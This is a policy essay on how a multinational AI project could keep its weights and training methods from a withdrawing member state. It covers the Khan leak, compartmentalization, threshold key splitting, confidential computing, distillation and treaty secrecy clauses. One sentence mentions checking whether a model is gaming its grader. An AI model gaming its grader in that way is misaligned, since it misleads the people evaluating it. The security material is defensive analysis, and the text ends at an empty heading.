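If the supplier pulled out, an operator could run the centrifuges it had but could not build more. A state allowed to use a joint AI model without seeing its weights or recipe would be in a similar position, except that it could use the model's answers to train its own model through distillation. A buyer can't learn much about how to build a centrifuge from enriched uranium.

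### What A. Q. Khan saw

The best-known failure of need-to-know in a multinational plant happened in Urenco's early years. In May 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). He had no clearance for the plant but went back many times with his employers' consent.

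His clearance level is unclear. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file, says in one place that he was cleared no higher than "restricted" and in another that he was cleared to "secret". Either way, because he came from outside the three member countries, their joint commission had to approve his access, but nobody told the commission. The Dutch later forced a security officer to retire over this.

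Khan's job was to strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges, which did not require him to know how the whole machine worked. But in late 1974 his superiors had him translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, and he could study them unsupervised for 16 days. He also spent several days in a part of the plant called the "brain box", and staff saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area.

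Khan also took classified reports home, after volunteering his wife to translate them into English, according to a secret 1979 Dutch investigation quoted by the radio program VPRO Argos in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005). The investigation concluded that he had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO, which the investigators thought might include the newest Dutch design. Argos argued from the report's appendices that it certainly included that design.

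India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan in December, taking copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer. His laboratory there first enriched uranium in April 1978, with a machine adapted from one of the German designs. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

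The partner governments learned of this late. Hansard (1980) records a British member of parliament asking why the Dutch had waited four years to tell London about the breaches. The prime minister replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials in the Netherlands had understood what Khan was doing. Germany's designs had leaked through a Dutch subcontractor, where German security officers had no control over who saw them.

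Khan's case shows how support work can give someone access that his main job would never have allowed. An AI project with national modules would have people in similar positions, including the engineers who connect one country's code to another's and those who diagnose failed training runs. The case is not evidence that well-run modules leak, because Urenco broke its own rules and Khan didn't come from a departing member state.

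### Where AI training resists division

A jet engine is fairly easy to divide because engineers can specify in advance what one section needs from another, such as air pressure or shaft speed. Nobody can specify training data so exactly. Its effect depends on the model's size and design and on what post-training will build on, and becomes clear only after a model has trained on it.

Technical reports that two Chinese companies published in late 2024 and 2025 give examples of how closely the main choices depend on each other:

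- **Architecture and infrastructure.** DeepSeek's V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 8 of its 256 experts for each fragment of text, and the experts sit on different machines. Connections between machines are slower than those inside one, so the designers limited each fragment to experts on at most four machines.
- **Architecture and intended use.** Moonshot gave its Kimi K2 model 64 attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other. Doubling the number would have improved the model slightly but made it 83% more expensive to run on very long inputs. Moonshot wanted the model to carry out long tasks as an agent, so it kept to 64.
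- **Pretraining and reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek got excellent results from reinforcement learning on its large base model. A much smaller model learned more from imitating the large one's answers than from reinforcement learning of its own. A post-training team therefore can't choose its method without knowing what the base model can do.

Problems also cross these boundaries. If a model's errors suddenly increase during training, the cause may be a batch of garbled text, a faulty chip, rounding in the arithmetic or a badly chosen setting. Someone has to look at the data, the hardware logs and the code together. These companies had all the relevant people in one organization, so their reports can't prove that a divided laboratory would fail, but they suggest that its teams would have to share much of the recipe with each other.

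Other work is easier to assign to one country. The judgments in this table are inferences:

| Work | What the module needs from the project | What it delivers | What its staff could still take home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Permission to query the model | Scores and examples of failures | Knowledge of the model's weaknesses |
| Data-center operation | Job schedules and hardware alarms | Working chips | Files, unless encryption protects them |
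| Licensed or expert-written data | Format and quality rules | Finished datasets | Copies of the data and ways to judge its quality |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Reports on how the model solves or cheats on them | Tasks and graders | Skill in designing tasks |

Evaluation may even benefit from separation, since a training team that can't see the test questions can't tune the model to them. Data center operations are also easy to separate if each training run stays at one site. Splitting a run between sites is harder. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way, although methods have improved since.

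### One exit, two laboratories

Suppose Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom each send 60 people to a joint laboratory. They plan a 100-day training run on 32,000 chips in Canada. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $1.5 million a day. On day 50 Germany withdraws, and its staff lose access that evening.

In the modular version of the laboratory, Britain prepares the data, Germany designs the architecture and writes the pretraining code, Japan does the post-training, and Canada evaluates models and runs the data center. In the mixed version, each of these four functions has a team of 60, with 15 people from each country.

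| | National modules | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining staff left on day 51 | None | 45 of 60 |
| What Germany knows | Architecture and pretraining in full, the rest through interfaces | Most of every function |
| Who repairs the gap | People from other modules, using German code and documents | The remaining members of each team |
| Likely effect on the run | Continues until it needs an expert | Continues with fewer people on call |

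The modular laboratory still has the code and the latest saved copy of the model, so the run need not stop that night. But training at this scale is often interrupted. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant work by engineers. At the same rate per chip, the joint run would have about 750 interruptions in its last 50 days. About five of those would require engineers who know the system, and the only ones who do have just gone home to Germany.

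The Japanese team is probably best placed to take over pretraining, because its post-training work uses much of the same code. If it needed six weeks to learn the rest, the chips would cost about $65 million in that time, though the project could use them for other experiments. Written instructions would help, but the laser builders Collins studied found them a poor substitute for someone who had done the work. Once Japan had learned pretraining, it would know two of the four modules, so its departure would do far more damage.

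In the mixed laboratory, the 45 remaining pretraining engineers could probably finish the run on time, unless the Germans included a specialist nobody else could replace. But Germany would gain much more by leaving this laboratory than by leaving the modular one. It would have 15 experienced people for each function, and if it could find enough chips, it could start on a similar model almost at once. If it left the modular laboratory, it would have 60 pretraining experts, but it would need to find its own data and either rely on published post-training methods or invent new ones.

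The result also depends on who leaves and when. If Japan had left the modular laboratory on day 50 instead, pretraining could have continued while the others spent 50 days preparing to take over post-training. If Canada had left, the project would have lost the data center, and mixing the research teams would not have helped.

A compromise would be to give each country a separable module and leave the connected decisions to a small, mixed core team. If the core team had ten people from each country, the project could lose Germany and still have 30 people who understood the whole design. Germany's other 50 staff would know little beyond their own module, but its ten core members would still leave knowing how to build the model.

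## Training models without seeing the whole recipe or the weights

Members of a joint AI project's core team would take less knowledge home with them if the project's computing systems let researchers run experiments without seeing most of the recipe. Some AI companies already offer something like this to customers. In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers adapt its GPT-3.5 Turbo model by uploading examples. Customers could then query their version, but they never received its weights or saw the training code. Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives researchers more control. They write the training procedure on their own computers and the service runs each step on its cluster, so they don't have to know how it spreads a model over many chips.

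Those customers adapt a finished model with their own data and methods. The project's researchers would be trying to improve the model itself, so they would need to see more of it.

### One training job, from request to result

Suppose a German data researcher has written a filter that removes badly translated web pages and wants to know whether it improves the model. She works in her team's code repository, which contains data filters and nothing from the pretraining or post-training teams. She can start the training program from there, but only as a finished package, because its source code is in another repository. Her request identifies the data by a label, such as "web pages, batch 12", and the system applies her filter to the whole batch without copying the batch to her machine. She can look at a few thousand sample pages, because she needs to see some of the text to write the filter.

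She leaves the training settings blank. After she submits the request, a service that the pretraining team controls fills them in, along with the architecture and the rest of the data mix. The RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists a measure called "just-in-time coalescing", which appears to work the same way, bringing sensitive pieces together only when a job needs them.

The job runs on a remote cluster that she can't log in to. Twelve hours later she receives a chart of the model's errors during training and its scores on agreed tests, alongside the same results for a run without her filter. The test model stays on the cluster. A gateway records everything that leaves the site and limits how much can leave each day. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 200 days. Anthropic announced a control of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude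 Opus 4.

The table shows what each control leaves open. Its entries are inferences.

| Control | What the researcher gets | What she could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Separate code repositories | Her own team's code, and other programs as packages | What the packages do, though not how |
| Data labels | Descriptions and samples | What kinds of text the project uses |
| Settings from another team | Blank fields | The model's rough size, from how long jobs take |
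| Remote cluster | A place in the queue | Details in error messages when a job fails |
| Limited outputs | Charts and test scores | Whether her own method works |
| Cap on outgoing data | Small files | Anything short enough to remember |

This system hides other teams' work from her, but it can't hide the results of her own. If she runs 200 such jobs in a year, she will go home knowing which filters help and roughly how much.

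Failed jobs are a weak point, because the researcher can't see everything she might need to find the cause. A small support team could handle these failures, but its members would then see inside everyone's jobs and be among the best-informed people in the project, even if their titles didn't suggest it.

### Two-person approval and split keys

Some requests, such as copying the weights to another site, are too risky for one person to make alone. With two-person approval, the system carries out a request only after two authorized people confirm it. In a joint project, the two should come from different member states. In a laboratory with 60 people from each of four countries, two approvers picked at random would come from the same country about a quarter of the time.

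An administrator who controls the approval software could change the rule. Threshold encryption avoids this by building the rule into the key. The project encrypts the weights with a secret key and splits the key into shares. Any group of a chosen size can use its shares to decrypt the weights, while a smaller group learns nothing about the key.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key, based on the fact that two points determine a straight line. To split a key among three people so that any two can recover it, the key's owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key, but one person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

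Requiring six people takes a more complicated curve:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and the other five coefficients are random. The first member receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any six of these values determine the curve and therefore k, while five are compatible with every possible k. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. In more elaborate schemes, each member does part of the decryption with their share, so the complete key never exists on one machine.

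Forethought's plan would split control of the weights among nine founding members. Decrypting the weights would require six of the nine members, or two thirds, so any four could block it. The United States would hold a majority of the votes but would still need five others to agree.

Forethought's draft treaty has no rule for what happens to the shares when a member leaves, but the mathematics shows what the others would have to do. Suppose Japan withdraws. Its share is still a valid point on the curve, so Japan and any five of the other eight could open the file. Yet two thirds of eight is 5⅓, which means that six of the remaining members should have to agree. The problem gets worse with each exit if the project keeps using the original shares:

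| Founding members left | Approvals needed under the two-thirds rule | Shares held by former members | Remaining members they would need to open the file | Could the remaining members open it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Yes, if six agree |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Yes, if six agree |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Only if all agree |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | No |

After four exits, the project couldn't open its own model without help from a state that had left.

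The remaining eight should therefore encrypt the weights with a new key, issue new shares from a new random curve, and destroy the old shares. Japan may have kept a copy of the encrypted file, which the old key would still open. If five of the eight kept their old shares, Japan could open its copy with their help. At least four of them have to destroy their shares to rule this out, and no member can prove that it hasn't kept a duplicate. It would help to store every share from the beginning in hardware that can use it but never reveal it.

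### Keeping the weights secret while chips use them

Threshold encryption protects the weights only in storage. Chips need the decrypted weights to train or run a model, because methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models. If a model serves users around the clock, its weights therefore stay decrypted the whole time, and the six members who approved the decryption may have no control over the building where the model runs.

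Confidential computing reduces the number of places where the decrypted weights exist. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA's AI chips. The job runs in a sealed part of the machine that the operator cannot read or alter, and the hardware encrypts data moving between chips. Before anyone sends in a secret, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. In a check called attestation, outsiders can compare the signature against the manufacturer's and confirm that the machine is running the program they expect.

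A joint project could combine attestation with split keys. Each member would run a server that holds its share of the key and releases it only to a sealed machine running an approved program. If Germany hosted one of the data centers and left the project, the other members' servers would stop releasing shares to that data center. Germany would have the chips and some encrypted files, but it couldn't start the model again.

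This protection used to slow training considerably. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that each training step on four chips took 8.68 times as long on average across their test models. For the largest version of GPT-2, a step took 41.6 times as long, which fell to about three times as long when they grouped the chips' messages into larger packets.

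Asad and Grunseid measured much smaller slowdowns on eight newer chips in one server. A training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion weights and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. With a less precise number format that normally speeds up training, the slowdown for the first model rose to 24%. The two studies divided the work among the chips differently, so the comparison overstates or understates the progress by an unknown amount. In both, encrypting the traffic between chips was the main cause of the slowdown.

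For the 100-day run in the previous section, a 13% penalty would add about 13 days and nearly $20 million. The real penalty could be much higher, because that run would connect thousands of servers and Asad and Grunseid tested only one. In confidential mode, chips in different servers have to exchange data through the main processors instead of directly. The mode also disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they measured only its speed and assumed it was secure.

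This protection may be least secure where a joint project needs it most. Academic researchers reported in October 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat Intel's and AMD's versions. A state that hosts a data center can get that access, most easily after it has left the project. Attestation also relies on the chip manufacturers' signatures, and the main manufacturers are American. A coalition that excluded the United States would have to trust American companies to confirm that its own machines were secure.

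### Splitting the model between participants

Another way to protect the weights is never to put all of them in one place. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers trained a model this way over the internet on 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards. The software split the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each computer only one. A computer received intermediate results from the previous stage, did its part of the calculation and passed the results on. The designers compressed these messages by a factor of about 100 so that ordinary internet connections could carry them.

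The model had 8.6 billion weights and trained on 500 billion fragments of text in 40 days. For the computing power available, the run processed 63% as much text as a comparable run in a data center. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it, which is encouraging for a project that expects members to leave. But the run was small, taking roughly 2.6 × 10^22 operations, thousands of times fewer than the largest runs of 2025.

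Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. But their diagram of the system shows that their own company, Pluralis Research, hosts services that save the state of the run. If those saved copies cover all seven stages, Pluralis has the full weights.

A participant could also collect the stages one at a time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a defense. At the boundary between two stages, the software multiplies the weights on one side by a random matrix T and those on the other by its inverse, T⁻¹. The two cancel out, so the model gives the same answers. The software repeats this regularly with new matrices and discards the old ones, so neighboring stages copied at different times no longer work together.

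In tests on three sizes of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million weights, the method added 1.6% to training time and hardly changed the result. When Long and colleagues joined mismatched stages of a model with a billion weights, the combined model performed about as badly as an untrained one. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same standard. They simulated everything on a single machine, so delays between real participants could add to the training time.

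The defense assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the computers. A member state could easily control a quarter of them. Suppose four states supply equal numbers of machines to a system with seven stages and ten copies of each. If the system assigns the machines at random, the chance that a particular state holds at least one copy of a given stage is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. The chance that it holds all seven stages at once is about two in three, treating the assignments as independent. Changing the matrices wouldn't help, because stages copied at the same moment still fit together.

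The project would have to assign stages by country instead, and give each stage to at least two countries so that the project could survive a member's exit. Two members that left together might then have the whole recipe between them, as in the earlier example of Canada, Germany and Japan. Long and colleagues also intend the code and data to be open to all participants, so their method protects the weights but not the recipe. They acknowledge that it also stops safety evaluators from inspecting the weights.

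*FlexOlmo* (2025) divides the training data instead. Each data owner trains an expert module alongside a shared public model and contributes the module without revealing the data. The developers then merge the modules, and can leave any out when they run the model. They tested this with seven specialized datasets, some standing in for private ones. *FlexMoRE* (2026) extends the approach to smaller modules. If a country left, it could keep its data, and the others could keep using its module or switch it off. But anyone who has the merged model has every member's module, so this approach protects members' data from each other more than it keeps the model from a departing member.

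*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a similar limit. Participants train separate blocks of a network, each with its own training target, which takes much less memory than training the full model. In one small test, the resulting model's prediction error was within about 0.04 of an ordinary model's error of about 1.32. After training, the participant who assembles the blocks into one model has the complete weights.

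### RAND's five security levels

None of these systems does much to protect the recipe itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, each matched to an opponent with a certain staff and budget. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Opponent it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Basic login and network security |
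| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Informal need-to-know within teams |
| 3 | Ten experienced criminals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements; monitoring of what passes between them |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service using 100 people and $10 million over a year | Separate encryption for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive insights |
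| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion over several years | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments; isolated buildings; possibly living quarters on site |

For Level 5, the report claims only that a system "could plausibly" stop most such operations.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the organizing principle because an organization can't lock up insights the way it can lock up weights. It has to reduce how many places contain the insights and how many people know all of them, and compartments do both. The experts they consulted strongly agreed on this but disagreed about whether the stricter measures are worth their drawbacks.

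RAND's security levels are a poor guide to what a project would lose when a member state leaves. RAND models the insider as one person who breaks the rules, and Level 4 is supposed to prevent any single insider from gathering a complete set of insights. But a departing state has dozens of insiders who have followed the rules, and it needs no budget to debrief them. Even Level 5 would not stop them from pooling what they know unless the project also closed some compartments to whole national teams.

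Level 5 also requires cleared staff. Unless one body vetted everyone, each member would have to accept the others' clearance decisions, as Groves did when Britain vouched for Fuchs.

### Shared code and internal assistants

Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. According to five people familiar with the company's practices, anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search through it.

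OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the shared repository contains only some of its code and leaves out the critical details of its models and their weights. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and some of what they described was past practice. Both accounts could be true, since an engineer can learn a lot from the ordinary code around a secret method without seeing the method.

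A joint project that started with one shared repository would have trouble dividing it later. Repositories normally keep every earlier version of the code, so a team that lost access to the current version could still read last year's unless the project also divided the history. Discussions about the code need the same limits. In 2023 an outsider took details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model from the company's systems, and OpenAI said the intruder had reached only chat channels open to all its staff.

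Internal AI assistants make poorly compartmentalized files easier to search. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI assistant to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, he didn't need to know where the documents were, because he could ask the assistant.

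Even an assistant with only its user's permissions could combine details from many permitted files to infer something none of them states, much faster than a person could. At Level 4, RAND's framework rules out coding assistants that run on outside systems. A joint project could also run a separate assistant for each compartment and keep records of what people ask. The records would help the security office estimate what each national team had learned as a group, which it can't determine from access lists alone.

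### Distillation by members

Members can also train their own models on the joint model's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train small models to imitate its large one. If a member government had 10,000 employees who each asked the joint model 20 questions a day, it would have that many answers in four days.

Most of those answers would make poor training material. DeepSeek selected its examples carefully, and most showed the model reasoning through a problem, whereas officials would mainly ask for summaries and drafts. A project could therefore look for accounts that submit thousands of difficult mathematics or programming problems. It could also hide the model's reasoning from users, since the reasoning is often the most useful part for training an imitator.

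Limits on outgoing data would barely slow someone copying the model's answers. If an average answer with its reasoning were 4,000 tokens long, 800,000 answers would take up about 13 gigabytes. Under the 10-gigabyte daily limit, copying them out would take two days, compared with 200 days for the weights.

Some of the project's own staff need more than the model's final answers. A post-training team has to read the model's reasoning to see whether it is solving problems properly or gaming its grader, and an evaluation team has to ask it thousands of hard questions. The project can require both teams to work on its own cluster and keep the answers there. It has less control over a member's universities and companies, which may have good reasons to ask the same kinds of questions. When the member gives notice, the project can cut off their access at once, but they may already have been saving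 the answers for months.

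## Secrecy duties that continue after a state withdraws

The treaty that sets up a joint AI project can require members to keep the project's secrets after they leave. If it doesn't, what a departing state still owes depends on a general rule of international law that is unclear about secrets.

### The default rule

When a treaty ends, Article 70 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases the parties "from any obligation further to perform the treaty", according to the English text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's law gazette. Ending the treaty does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation the parties created earlier by carrying it out. When one state withdraws from a treaty with several members, both rules apply between it and each of the others from the day its withdrawal takes effect. The treaty can provide otherwise, or its parties can agree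 otherwise.

Suppose the project gives Germany a file on post-training methods in 2028, and Germany withdraws in 2030. The other members would argue that Germany took on a duty of secrecy when it accepted the file, and that this duty survives its withdrawal. Germany could reply that it has to keep the secret every day, so secrecy counts as further performance, which it no longer owes. Article 70 doesn't settle the question. The other members would probably have a stronger case over a file that Germany accepted on written conditions than over something a German engineer heard in conversation.

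The article also has little bearing on the engineer himself. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted it, explained in 1966 that the rule on earlier rights and obligations covers those of states, not the vested interests of individuals.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, as in Forethought's draft, Article 56 of the Convention allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must also give at least twelve months' notice. The members could spend that year arguing about whether the state may leave while its staff are still working on the project.

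### Clauses in existing treaties

Some treaties state explicitly that secrecy continues. They include the ITER Agreement, which governs the fusion project in France, the Euratom Treaty, which set up Europe's atomic energy community in 1957, and the 1997 agreement among NATO members on the security of information. Another example is the Confidentiality Annex of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the convention's inspectors and other staff, who see inside chemical plants around the world.

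| Treaty | Whom the duty binds | How long it lasts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER Agreement | Members and the ITER Organization | Beyond withdrawal, with no end date | Talks and mediation; arbitration only if both sides agree to it |
| Euratom Treaty | Officials and others who learn protected information through Euratom | Beyond the end of their duties, with no end date | Member states must prosecute on request |
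| Chemical Weapons Convention | Staff of the convention's secretariat | Beyond employment with no end date; individual secrecy agreements last five years after it | Discipline and, in serious cases, loss of immunity |
| NATO agreement | Member states | Obligations already contracted survive a state's departure | None specified |

The ITER agreement, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), allows any member except the host, Euratom, to withdraw after it has been in force for ten years. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. If the financial year matches the calendar year, a member that gave notice in January 2027 would stay in until the end of 2028. The same rule in an AI project would give a state that had already decided to leave almost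 two more years of access.

A member that withdraws from ITER still owes its contribution to the construction cost, and also a share of the cost of dismantling the reactor if it leaves while ITER is operating. The annex on information preserves all intellectual property rights and obligations after withdrawal, so the departing state keeps its licenses to use other members' results. A joint AI project that copied this clause would preserve both a departing member's duty to keep the project's methods secret and its right to use them.

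The annex protects know-how only if it is unpublished, confidential and "in written or otherwise documented form". It therefore doesn't cover tacit knowledge or unrecorded lessons from failed experiments. Members must mark confidential information when they give it to the ITER Organization, which pays for any damage if it misuses that information. The annex sets no comparable payment for a state that leaves and misuses what it knows.

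Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty requires anyone who learns protected information through their work or dealings with Euratom to keep it secret, even after those dealings end. Each member state must treat a breach as an offense under its own secrecy laws, and must prosecute an offender within its jurisdiction if another member or the Commission asks. The rule is strong while a state remains a member, but after it leaves, its prosecutors may see no reason to charge someone for telling their own government what they learned abroad.

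The Confidentiality Annex forbids the secretariat's staff to disclose confidential information even after they leave. They also sign individual secrecy agreements, which apply during employment and for five years afterward. A former inspector who disclosed confidential information in the sixth year after leaving would break the annex but not the agreement, which is probably easier to enforce. Under the annex, the organization is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a country whose secrets leaked could see the person punished but receive no compensation.

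The NATO agreement forbids members to use classified information for purposes outside the alliance's treaty, or to pass it to outsiders without the consent of whoever produced it. A state may leave with a year's notice, but leaving does not affect obligations it has "already contracted". That wording still does not rule out Germany's argument about the file.

### What Britain kept and lost after Brexit

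Britain left the EU and Euratom on January 31, 2020, and a transition period kept most EU rules in force there until the end of the year. Under Article 74 of the Withdrawal Agreement, the rules on EU and Euratom classified information continue to apply, with no end date, to everything Britain obtained before the transition ended. They also protect what Britain had given the EU. EU industrial security rules still apply to companies' classified contracts if the bidding began before the transition ended.

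Either side can take a dispute under the agreement to arbitration without the other's fresh consent. If the loser doesn't comply, the arbitrators can order it to pay a lump sum or a regular penalty. If it still refuses, the other side can suspend some of its own obligations. ITER has no enforcement process this strong. It helped that Britain and the EU were negotiating over trade, money and citizens' rights at the same time, so each had a great deal to lose. A state that leaves an AI project may have fewer ties to its former partners.

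The Withdrawal Agreement also let the EU treat Britain as a non-member during the transition if taking part in a continuing program would have given it sensitive security information reserved for members. When the transition ended, Britain lost its general right to use the EU's networks and databases. It also took over from Euratom the inspection of its own civil nuclear material and had to pay for the EU inspection equipment that stayed in the country.

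The hardest argument was over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Galileo has an encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service, designed to resist jamming and false signals. Countries outside the EU can use it only under special agreements. British companies had built the navigation payloads for most of the satellites and had worked on the security of the encrypted service. In January 2018, two years before Brexit, the EU decided to move Galileo's backup security center from England to Spain. It also told Britain that British companies could not work on the secure parts of the system after Britain left.

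Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion and objected strongly. In May 2018 its government warned that excluding British companies could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost up to €1 billion more. Britain had an obvious interest in making that forecast, but an exclusion may also cost the remaining members money. Later that year Britain gave up on using Galileo for its armed forces and planned its own system, which officials expected to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. It canceled the plan in 2020.

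The EU could withhold keys, contracts and future designs, but it could not take back what British engineers already knew about building the payloads. Britain seems to have abandoned its own system because of cost rather than a lack of knowledge. For an AI project, Galileo is an encouraging example of how to cut off access before exit, but it provides little evidence about whether secrecy law can restrain a state that has the money and the will to build its own system.

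### The state, its companies and its staff

The departing state, its companies and its engineers owe different duties, and the project would have to enforce each in a different way.

A departing state's duty of secrecy comes from the treaty. States have immunity, so a foreign court usually can't hear a claim against one without its consent, and the ITER Agreement expressly preserves its members' immunity. The remaining members can take the departing state to an international tribunal only if that state has accepted the tribunal's authority, which it is most likely to do when it joins the project.

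A company's duty normally comes from its contract. One US government contract attaches the whole ITER treaty and its information annex (US Department of Energy, *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*). A subcontract clause in Law Insider's *Contract No. DE-AC02-09CH11466* (2019) gives the ITER Organization ownership of any intellectual property that the supplier's employees generate while on loan to it. Through such clauses, a company takes on duties that the treaty alone might not impose.

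Individual staff owe secrecy under their employment contracts and any separate agreements they sign. ITER's staff may not take instructions from any government in their work, and members must not try to influence them. But these ITER rules apply only to people doing their jobs there, so they don't cover an engineer who has gone home and whose government invites him to a meeting.

If the project sues that engineer in his own country, the treaty may have no force in court unless parliament has passed a law to carry it out, and parliament can repeal that law after the state withdraws. The state could also forbid its courts to enforce the engineer's contract, or order him to tell what he knows.

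Even a friendly country's courts may refuse to enforce a secrecy duty. In the 1980s Britain sued in Australia to stop Peter Wright, a retired British intelligence officer living in Tasmania, from publishing his memoir *Spycatcher*. The High Court of Australia ruled against Britain in 1988 because it would not enforce a foreign government's interest in its own security. A joint AI project might do better if an ordinary company employed its staff and sued as their employer. The case would then look more like a commercial dispute, although the judges would still know which governments owned the company.

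### Proving that someone used what he remembered

An engineer can remember that one way of ordering the training data works better than another without leaving the kind of evidence that copying a file does. When the self-driving car company Waymo sued Uber in 2017, its evidence of copying included about 14,000 files that an engineer had allegedly downloaded before he left.

The law in many countries also lets employees use their general skills in a new job. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, for example, gives no ground for limiting employees' use of experience and skills they acquired honestly in the normal course of their work. An AI engineer's judgment about training runs combines such skills with the project's secrets, and a court would have trouble separating the two.

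The possibility of independent discovery makes a breach even harder to prove. Suppose a court initially sees a 50% chance that a returning engineer passed on a method. If he did, there is a 90% chance that his country's new laboratory uses it two years later. If he didn't, there is a 30% chance that the laboratory has found it independently. Finding the method in the laboratory's code would then raise the probability that he passed it on to 75%, which might be enough in a civil case but not in a criminal one. If other developers had come close to the same method by then, and the chance of independent discovery was therefore 80%, the probability would rise to only 53%. The court would also need to see the code, which the departing state could refuse to show.

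### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods

Companies sometimes put an end date on access to confidential AI research. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and has rights to much of its technology. Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, Microsoft's research rights covered the "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" and would last through 2030 or until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products ran through 2032.

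The research category included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. It excluded model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and intellectual property related to data centers. Microsoft kept its separate rights to all of these. The definition of a research method was therefore an important part of the deal. A joint AI project would need to define the term too, and especially to decide whether it covers architecture.

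The AGI condition proved awkward. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a press report that an earlier agreement defined AGI by the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a revision under which Microsoft's license to models and products would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

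Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read it similarly. But the phrase is about payments, and the announcement doesn't mention research rights, so the public terms leave it unclear whether those rights could still end before 2030. The April agreement was apparently still current at the end of October, when Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) described it. A treaty would do better to use calendar dates than a milestone its members might define differently.

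The published dates limit how long Microsoft may use the methods. The full contract may also set how long Microsoft must keep them secret, but the published dates do not. Microsoft's engineers will still remember the methods in 2031. An end date also gives the holder a reason to learn as much as it can while it has access. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the company planned to "fully exploit" its access to OpenAI's models and products, according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will ‘Exploit’ Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026).

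Microsoft and OpenAI both have strong reasons to keep their promises. Infobae reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its OpenAI agreements in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales, and owned 24% of OpenAI. A state that has left an AI project may have no comparable stake in it, unless the project still holds some of the state's money.

### A clause for a joint AI project

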